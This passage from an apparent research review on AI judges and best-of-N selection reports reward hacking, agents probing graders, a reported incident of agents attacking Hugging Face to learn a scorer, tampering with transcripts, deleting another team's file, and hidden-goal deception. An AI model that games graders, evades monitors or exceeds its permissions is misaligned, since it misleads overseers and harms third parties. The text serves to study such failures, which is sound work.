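In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent applies selection pressure of its own. For example, a generator might privately write 25 drafts for each candidate and submit the one it expects to score highest. If it predicts the scores perfectly, a user who asks for four candidates gets the best of 100. In Gans's example with three outputs, this lowers expected quality from 0.844 to 0.466, even though the user chose the best N. The user's N no longer measures the selection pressure, because the generator did much of the selecting before the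 judge scored anything.

### When all candidates share an aim, and when only some do

If the generator writes every candidate to win approval for the same bad answer, the full loss in quality occurs at N = 1. With a larger N, the judge can select a more convincing defence of that answer, which raises the judge score without making the answer better or worse.

N matters much more when only some candidates are written to win the judge's approval. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is written to exploit the judge, and that such a candidate always wins if it appears. An exploit then wins 15% of the time with N = 16, 80% with N = 160 and almost always with N = 1,000. Checking a few outputs drawn one at a time, without selection, would probably miss it.

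This calculation assumes that candidates are independent, which fails if their writers can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. An agent cheated if it passed an automated check without doing the task properly. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a loop shows each round's winner to the writers of the next, one successful cheat could therefore turn the second situation into the first.

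### Errors, habits and aims

Three kinds of generator can produce the same false positive. The first makes a mistake that the judge happens to miss. The second has been shaped by training to produce what judges approve, like Zhou's model, which trained on its own approvals. The third has an internal model of the judge and uses it to predict what the judge rewards and aim for that.

A generator shaped by training can exploit a judge without reasoning about the judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model may just have a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. Penalising the cheats that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. A monitor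 that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later.

Højmark and colleagues call the third kind of behaviour *reward-seeking*. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text says that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

To measure this tendency, they change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature $f$, such as a style of writing code, and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

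$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ and $D$ stand for the preferences of the grader and the developer. A model that uses the feature 80% of the time in the first copy and 20% in the second has a gap of 60 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap. Giving the authorities opposite preferences matters because a model that merely learned about the feature, or assumed the user liked it too, might also start using it more.

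The researchers applied the test to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the measure, the researchers tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat. The model already had a gap of 33 points on one coding feature before this training, and the gap rose to 86 points afterward.

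Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The result may depend on the model, the length of training or the kinds of task, and two training runs are too few to tell.

If a user replaces the judge, a shaped generator keeps producing the patterns that won the old judge's approval, which may not work on the new one. A generator that aims at the judge can adapt without further training as soon as it has information about the change.

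### One adviser before a weaker judge

Researchers can study persuasion by assigning a model an answer to defend, without waiting for it to develop a goal of its own. In a set-up called *consultancy*, the model argues for its assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), a consultant argued for a right or wrong answer to a question about a text that the judge could not read. In the best-of-N version, the consultant wrote N arguments, and a preference model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This model also lacked the text, so it could not check the arguments against it. As N grew, persuasiveness rose more for consultants with the wrong answer than for those with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell.

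Accuracy could fall even if arguments for wrong answers were no more persuasive than arguments for right ones. Suppose the judge's leaning towards the right answer is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so that the judge is right 69% of the time unaided. A consultant shifts this leaning by a fixed amount towards the answer it defends, and two opposed advocates each do the same.

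| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 69% |
| One consultant, shift of 2 | 53% |
| One consultant, shift of 3 | 50% |
| Two equally persuasive advocates | 69% |
| Two advocates, right side stronger by 0.5 | 84% |
| Two advocates, wrong side stronger by 0.5 | 50% |

With a shift of 2, the judge is right 99% of the time when the consultant is right and 7% of the time when the consultant is wrong. More persuasion can barely improve the first figure, but it can still reduce the second. In the limit, the judge accepts every answer the consultant argues for and is right half the time. This model leaves out the information that real consultants also pass on. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, even consultancy helped judges do better than they did with no arguments.

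Best-of-N resembles consultancy whenever the candidates are all written with the same aim, because each argues for itself and there is no incentive for any of them to point out the others' flaws.

### Two opposed debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. In the table, adding an opponent restores the judge's unaided accuracy, because an advantage that both sides share cancels out. The judge does better than that only if the side with the right answer is more persuasive.

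Khan and colleagues found that models won more debates when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed. With debate, stronger judges reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the text. So selecting for persuasiveness can make the same judge more or less accurate, depending on whether anyone argues the other side.

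Some of debate's benefit could come from the judge hearing both cases, even if neither side refutes the other. Arnesen and colleagues designed two controls for this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters average its two verdicts. Averaging can correct for a judge that agrees too readily with whoever is speaking. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant replies to the other. Any gain from debate over double consultancy measures what refutation adds.

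Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden text, so the debaters knew nothing about the question that the judge could not read. Debate then did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results fit the last three rows of the table, since a debater defending the right answer may have no advantage without extra knowledge.

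Carro and colleagues' own experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and as the consultant. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken people, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. Judging by the percentages, the first group had about 92 judges and the second about 80. With groups of that size, the final difference of about 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically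 significant.

Among AI judges given no artificial prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though its drop could be due to chance. These results matter for best-of-N because the judge is usually a model.

Debate also doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors. If a judge believes a popular misconception, the debater defending it starts with an advantage. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win. The debaters' own beliefs can also favour one side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This helps the correct side when the models are right, but the wrong side when both debaters share a mistake.

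These limits matter more when debaters are trained, because they can learn what works on a particular judge. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) gave the first evidence that training through debate reduces cheating compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. Debate therefore seems to make exploitation harder without preventing it.

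### Agents that study their grader

In all these experiments, someone told the model to persuade. The models that Gao and colleagues considered too weak for adversarial failure in 2022 also had no way to learn about the judge. Current agents can run programs, search for information and work for days, and some have used these abilities to investigate their graders.

The largest known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked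 rather than stealing the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others.

These agents had a theory of their judge, gathered evidence about it and planned around it, which Gao and colleagues thought their models could not do. The case is weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

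How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

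Some of this cheating isn't aimed at a judge. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary. An average over scenarios can also hide which ones the cheating occurs in. A rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

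The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range of cheating rates in its cybersecurity tests, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. According to CyberScoop, it found no relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Gray Swan's lowest rate also belongs to one of the most capable models. Capability makes it possible for a model to target a judge's approval, but training seems to have a large influence on whether it does.

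### Keeping the judge secret

To win a judge's approval deliberately, an agent needs to know something about the judge. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, for example by not telling employees how they are evaluated. Garrabrant expects this to work only against adversaries that are not superintelligent.

Telling agents how their work will be judged does seem to invite cheating. In Vaid's experiments, agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The study's abstract gives no cheating rate for agents that knew nothing about the tests, so it is unclear how many of the cheaters secrecy would have stopped.

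Secrecy about how a judge works can deter cheating, but it can also backfire, as it did with the ExploitGym agents. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the strings that served as proof of success. They did not rely on it because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject strings obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. But uncertainty about the judge also gave the agents a reason to tamper with records and break into another company's systems to learn more.

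Secrecy also becomes less effective with use, because every verdict reveals something about the judge's preferences. An agent that learns which of its 16 candidates won can gain up to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits about them each time. A rejection doesn't necessarily discourage cheating either. Most of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A user can reduce these leaks by withholding both the scores and the losing candidates, but honest generators then also learn less from their mistakes.

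Garrabrant's only other idea is to choose a very simple measure and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to pursue its own goals. Suppose the goal is to reach Mars and the judge prefers the fastest plan. A plan that also serves an adversary's purposes may lose to a faster one that doesn't. But the fastest plan may involve acceleration that no passenger would survive. The approach trades adversarial failure for extremal failure, and Garrabrant says it is not a good plan.

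### Gaming a score and pursuing a hidden goal

An agent may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately doesn't separate the two, since a model might please its grader simply to score well, or to avoid modification and protect another objective. The difference matters most when grading stops. A model that only wants a high score then has no particular plan, whereas one with a hidden goal may have been waiting for the chance to pursue it. Garrabrant gives the second possibility as an example of adversarial Goodhart. In that example, an AI system does what people want in training, while it lacks the power to take over, and its good record leads people to trust it later.

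Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that aims for the grader's approval is a problem whatever its motive. It may do well on alignment tests and still behave badly when it isn't being graded. Training against its misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards, not its underlying preferences. They expect the tendency to aim for the grader's approval to grow as AI companies do more reinforcement learning.

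Hidden goals seem to have played little part in the July incident. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they tried to manipulate transcripts. A search for the worst cases found examples such as a malicious code contribution with a misleading description. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. These findings are strong evidence against a widespread hidden plan among the agents, because the investigators could read their private reasoning. The failed replication on Olmo 3 and the low cheating rates of some leading models also suggest that training for high scores does not necessarily produce a model that pursues them at any cost.

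But agents can do serious harm without a hidden goal. Hundreds of them attacked another company largely to find out how a benchmark's scorer worked. Cheating may also spread beyond the task where it started. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. But those agents were still trying to pass tests, and seeking power over people would be a much larger step.

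## How the generator's ability changes the rate of false approvals

A better generator makes fewer mistakes, so the judge has fewer chances to accept one. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. These two effects are easiest to separate when the judge can only accept or reject.

### The accuracy of accepted answers

Take a single problem, and let $p$ be the generator's accuracy on it, the chance that one answer is right. The judge accepts a share TPR (true positive rate) of the right answers and a share FPR (false positive rate) of the wrong ones. An answer is then right and accepted with probability $p \cdot \text{TPR}$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. The accuracy of accepted answers, called *precision*, is

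$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

As noted earlier, this share does not depend on the number of draws. To prove it for resampling until the judge accepts something, let $a$ be the denominator, the chance that the judge accepts any one answer. The first acceptance comes on attempt $k$ and is right with probability $(1-a)^{k-1}\, p \cdot \text{TPR}$. Adding this up over all $k$ gives

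$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-a)^{k-1}\, p \cdot \text{TPR} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{a},$$

which is the precision again.

Here are three cases in which the judge accepts 95% of right answers.

| Generator and problem | $p$ | FPR | False positives per 100 answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator, obvious errors | 0.2 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.70 |
| Strong generator, problem well within its ability | 0.8 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.93 |
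| Strong generator, problem at the edge of its ability | 0.2 | 0.30 | 24 | 0.44 |

On the easier problem, the judge is three times as likely to approve an error from the strong generator as one from the weak generator. The strong generator's accepted answers are still more reliable because it makes so few errors. On problems at the edge of its ability, its errors are common and convincing, and most of its accepted answers are wrong.

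The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If the judge's false positive rate triples, the generator's odds of being right must also triple to keep precision the same. A generator that was right 20% of the time would have to be right about 43% of the time.

Here, FPR means the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Some papers instead use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the strong generator on the easier problem, the FPR is 30%, but only 7% of accepted answers are wrong. A better generator can therefore have a higher false positive rate in one paper and a lower one in another.

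### Programs that pass their tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured precision with unit tests as the judge. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, the two sets of short Python problems mentioned earlier. Their gold standard was the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

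Weaker models had lower precision on both benchmarks, and precision rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. Precision here is an average over problems, so it is also the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited resampling. For many of the weaker models, that accuracy was below what GPT-4o achieved on a single attempt.

Most of the false positives that the researchers read had ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. False positives also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

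Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. But the trend could arise without this, simply because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If the tests passed a quarter of every model's wrong programs, precision would be 63% for a model with 30% accuracy, 86% for one with 60% and 97% for one with 90%.

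A strong model's wrong programs may be more likely to pass, since a program that fails only on an empty list is harder to catch than one that fails on every input. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 40% of its wrong programs pass. If all right programs pass, precision (the share of passing programs that are right) is 81% for the weak model and 93% for the strong one, even though the strong model's wrong programs are four times as likely to pass. Stroebl and colleagues also found that precision was higher for stronger models.

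The ceiling also depends on the quality of the tests. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems. People wrote the original tests, and tests written by a language model could be worse because they might also reject correct programs.

### Why later acceptances are worse

On a single problem, an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as reliable as one accepted on the first. But across a benchmark, answers accepted after more attempts are less reliable, because a problem that took many attempts is probably hard.

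Stroebl and colleagues model this with two levels of problem difficulty, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The generator succeeds on 87% of its attempts at easy problems, which make up 58% of the benchmark, and on 13% of its attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Applying the precision formula attempt by attempt gives these figures.

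| Attempt | Share of remaining problems that are hard | Precision of programs accepted on this attempt | Problems with a right program so far | Problems with a false positive so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 64% | 17% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 67% | 21% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 38% | 70% | 25% |
| No limit | – | – | 72% | 28% |

The tests reject only about 10% of programs on easy problems but 65% on hard ones, so after one rejection most of the remaining problems are hard. From then on, precision falls towards 37%, its value on hard problems. A stronger model with 75% accuracy on a single attempt would beat this model no matter how many programs the weaker model sampled.

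The table also shows why precision from a single round of judging can be misleading. Precision is 84% on the first attempt, but most of the accepted programs are for easy problems. Unlimited resampling returns one program for every problem, and only 72% of these programs are correct.

Suppose a right program is worth 1, a false positive is worth $-c$, and returning nothing is worth 0. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the precision of programs accepted on that attempt exceeds $c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is below about 0.6, the user in this example should always continue. For $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, which allows two attempts. For $c = 4$ it is 80%, so the user should stop after one. For $c = 10$ it is 91%, and the user should not use the generator at all.

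Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the reward from real samples. They shuffled 200 programs for each HumanEval problem 1,000 times and recorded the average reward for each limit on the number of attempts, without subtracting anything for computation. With $c = 4$, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The best limit was often below 10 in other settings too, but much higher for the Code Llama and Command models when the penalty for false positives was small. The researchers could not explain this difference. They also tried a range of penalties without measuring how much harm a bug does in practice, so their results don't establish five attempts as a general limit.

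### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution to a mathematics problem can match the answer key even though its reasoning is flawed. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies these false positives. The judge was a check of the final answer, and the gold standard was a person who read every step. Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models generated up to 256 solutions per problem, and in the best-of-N tests a reward model chose among them.

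As N grew, accuracy generally rose by both standards, but the gap between them remained. On harder benchmarks, a larger share of the right answers came from flawed solutions. On AIME, a difficult high-school competition, that share was lower for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made unjustified assumptions. A larger generator is therefore not always more reliable, and training on mathematics may matter more than size.

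Flawed solutions had a greater effect on pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is right. This is partly because more attempts allow more lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts on 23% of problems.

These false positives don't harm a user who needs only the number, but they do harm someone who needs a proof or wants to train a model on the solutions. The annotators also counted missing steps as flaws, so some of the false positives may be sound reasoning that the model did not write out in full. A language-model judge would not easily find the flaws, since even GPT-4o detected them poorly.

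### When errors are harder to detect

The errors of weak and strong generators are hard to compare because weak generators fail on easy problems, while strong ones fail mostly on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared errors only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judge wrote out its reasoning, then accepted or rejected the answer without seeing an answer key.

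For nearly all the judges, the false positive rate rose substantially with the generator's ability, while the true positive rate rose only slightly. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Some of that difference may arise because the judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but the trend also held for judges from other families and for judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

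Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, slipping in arithmetic or failing to give a final answer. A strong generator is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Among about 99,000 wrong answers classified by GPT-4.1-mini, those from stronger generators had fewer surface errors.

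Errors in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, a strong generator's answer may be right but count as an error, and the judge would be correct to accept it. But to explain the whole rise from 32% to 83%, the keys would have to be wrong for at least half of the problems compared.

An FPR of 83% makes a judge almost useless. With $L = \text{TPR}/\text{FPR}$, the gain from accepting only approved answers is largest when $p = 1/(\sqrt{L}+1)$, where it equals

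$$\frac{\sqrt{L}-1}{\sqrt{L}+1}.$$

If the judge accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, the largest possible gain would be about 5 percentage points. If it accepted 95% of right answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the largest possible gain would be about 27 points. These limits assume that the rates are the same for every problem.

The formula also helps explain why Zhou and colleagues, using GPT-4o as judge, found the largest gains for weak and medium generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B before judging but only 2.5 points less accurate afterwards. Even if all errors were equally easy to detect, the gain would be largest for a generator that is right less than half the time, because one that is nearly always right has little room to improve.

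When the generators were strong, GPT-4o had little advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

### Errors that the judge shares

Zhou and colleagues observed that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Suppose a judge solves 60% of questions with ten options each, and its errors are independent of the generator's and spread evenly over the wrong options. It then accepts about 4% of wrong answers, and for a generator with 50% accuracy, precision is 93%. If the judge still solves 60% of questions but chooses the same wrong option as the generator in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it accepts 24% of wrong answers and precision falls to 71%.

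*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. More accurate judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families. The paper measures a judge's benefit by its *verifier gain*, the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Gains were smallest when a model judged itself and largest across families. Even across families, gains shrank as the generator's solutions became more similar to the judge's own.

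Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by resampling answers for 144 generator-judge pairs. It predicted which pairs would improve most, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to choose between judges, but it is less reliable for predicting how much resampling will help. In the example with two levels of difficulty, verifier gain is 28 points, but unlimited resampling adds only 16.

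Strong models may gain little from judging their own answers because they have already checked their work and removed the errors they can recognise, leaving those they cannot. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A more accurate generator can raise a judge's false positive rate (FPR) without making the accepted answers any less accurate. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a check accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the generator applies the check itself and redrafts until an answer passes, its accuracy rises to 44%. A judge that repeats the same check, with the same results, then accepts everything. Its FPR has risen from 30% to 100%, but the accepted answers are still 44% accurate, as they were when only the judge applied the check. The generator's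 filtering raised its accuracy by removing the errors this judge could detect.

Using a judge from a different family does not guarantee independent errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often their answers agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but erred independently. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

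In one study, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges approved more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had 41% accuracy and the Llama model 51%. If those accuracies also apply to the free-text answers, the judge accepted at least 51% of the Qwen model's errors and at least 33% of the Llama model's. This would suggest that the weaker generator's errors passed more often, and that similarity to the judge can outweigh the generator's ability.

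More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this when they divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Errors were also more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture.

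Both results come from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also points out that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and that more accurate models may tend to choose them. In that case, models could share errors because of the questions rather than their training. The judge would still accept the same mistakes, and switching to another developer's model, or adding one to a panel of judges, would help less.

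### Two generators of different sizes

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the generator's size had little effect on how badly selection goes wrong. They repeated their tests with a generator of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger generator started with better outputs and gained less from selection. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which for best-of-N means almost the same N. The gap between judge score and gold score was also nearly the same. This held for judges with 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

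The researchers had expected the larger generator to overoptimise faster. They suggest that its extra size may only have made it better at imitating the human demonstrations in its training data. The experiment cannot establish a general rule because it tested only two generator sizes and used a reward model as the gold standard.

An equal gap also doesn't show that the judge detected both generators' errors equally well, because the gap is an average over all prompts and combines how often errors occur with how much the judge overrates them. The same problem arises when the judge only accepts or rejects answers. A generator with 20% accuracy and a false positive rate of 10% produces 8 false positives per 100 answers, and so does one with 60% accuracy and a false positive rate of 20%.

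### Fewer errors, but more convincing ones

Stroebl and colleagues found that when a generator is better, its accepted answers are more often right. Zhou and colleagues found that its wrong answers are also more often accepted. Both can be true, because the first result is about precision and the second is about the false positive rate. The effect on the user depends on which problems the better generator receives.

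If the problems stay the same, higher accuracy can easily make up for the higher FPR. When the FPR rises from 32% to 83%, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, the odds of a right answer must increase by a factor of 2.6 to keep precision the same, assuming a constant TPR. A generator that was right 30% of the time would need to be right 53% of the time. Many newer models would improve by that much on the problems given to the model they replace.

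But people also use better generators for harder problems. If accuracy on those problems is back at 20%, errors are as common as before and still more convincing. The judge may also reject more right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the TPR falls on hard problems, partly because judges get their own solutions wrong. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable judges. A TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.30 would give that average, and precision at $p = 0.2$ would then be 33%, compared with 44% in the earlier case.

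The generators in these studies are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the FPR keeps rising with ability. A team that changes its generator can measure the new FPR on a sample of the new model's errors on the team's current problems. Suppose the generator's accuracy is 20% and the judge's TPR is 0.95. If the team relies on an old FPR of 10% when the true figure is now 30%, it will expect 70% of accepted answers to be right, but only 44% will be.

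## Which failure dominates when the generator is capable

An experimenter with a gold standard and a second judge can often tell which Goodhart failure is occurring, because simple models of the four failures predict different patterns. A judge's false positive rate is not enough to identify the failure.

| Failure | True quality as N grows | Do the bad winners also fool an unrelated judge? | Does more training data for the judge help? | Present at N = 1? |
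|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Rises ever more slowly | Only as far as the judges share errors | Yes, it reduces the noise | No |
| Extremal | Rises, then falls | Often, if both judges learned from similar data | Only data on the unusual outputs | Rarely, unless training has made those outputs common |
| Causal | Rises less than the score suggests, or not at all | Yes, if it rewards the same feature | Only data in which the feature varies separately from quality | Yes |
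| Adversarial | Falls if a few candidates are exploits, stays low if all are | Depends on which judges the agent had in mind | Until the agent adapts | Yes, if all candidates share the aim |

The last column describes the average output. An unbiased judge also makes mistakes at N = 1, but they cancel out on average until selection favours overestimates. Heavy-tailed noise is one exception to these patterns, because it can make the regressional curve turn down.

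### Selection without training

Two experiments by Zhou help separate the effects of selection and training. In both, a small open model judges answers without seeing the correct one. In the programming experiment described at the start, the judge's approval of the selected program exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 at N = 1 and by 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.506 to 0.669) at N = 16, while the true pass rate barely changed.

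Approval rises mostly because each additional program gives the judge another chance to accept one. Suppose all 16 programs for a problem are wrong and the judge accepts each independently with probability 0.445. The probability that it accepts at least one is then over 99.9%. Even if the judge accepted only 5% of wrong programs, that probability would be 56%. The gap can therefore widen without unusual programs or any change in the generator.

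The gap also depends on how lenient the judge is. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs, the gap at N = 16 was −0.11 under a strict instruction and 0.72 under a lenient one. The gap's growth as N rises is better evidence of selection than its size.

The flat pass rate has two possible explanations. The judge may accept right and wrong programs for the same problem about equally often. Choosing among the accepted ones would then be effectively random, as Landesberg says of ties. Or few problems may have had both right and wrong programs among the 16, in which case even a perfect judge would have raised the pass rate only a little. The number of problems with at least one correct program would distinguish between the two explanations.

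### Training on the judge's approval

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark with its reasoning switched off. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes preferred answers more likely, to favour accepted answers over rejected ones. On 1,319 test problems, approval rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

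Nobody selected among answers at test time, so the whole effect appears at N = 1. Judges not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers. The rates for right answers below follow from Zhou's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
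| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
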